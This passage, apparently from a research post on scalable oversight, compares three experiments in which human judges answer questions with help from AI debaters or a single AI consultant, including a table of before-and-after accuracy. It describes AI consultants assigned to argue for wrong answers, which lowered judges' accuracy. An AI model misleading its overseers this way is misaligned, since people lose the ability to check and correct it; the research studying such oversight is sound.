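The sources didn't protect judges from a misleading consultant. Of the judges facing a consultant who argued for the wrong answer, 61% were right beforehand and only 37% afterwards, as calculated from the results Rahman and colleagues give for different groups of judges. Judges in the debates, who always heard an adviser argue for the right answer as well, became more accurate.

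Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no privileged information about the answers. One question was whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Debate made these judges more accurate, but only 57.6% of them were right afterwards. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of 92 people, which would give a margin of error of about 10 points, so these judges may have done no better than guessing.

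The table compares the three experiments with human judges and AI debaters. The 60% in the first row comes from a separate test with different questions. In the other two rows, the same people answered before and after.

| | Evidence for the judge | Consultancy: before and after | Debate: before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotes from a hidden story | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
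| Rahman and colleagues | Citations | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | No privileged source | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

In all three experiments, judges were 9 or 10 points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, so the benefit of a second debater doesn't seem to depend on verified quotes. The benefit of a single consultant might depend on them, since judges gained 18 points from a consultant who could show them verified quotes and nothing from consultants who couldn't.

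We would expect this pattern if verified quotes make even an untrustworthy adviser useful. But people rarely have opinions about a story they haven't read, whereas Rahman and colleagues recruited judges with firm views on COVID-19, and Carro and colleagues made sure that many of their judges started out mistaken. Such judges may be harder to help, with or without quotes.
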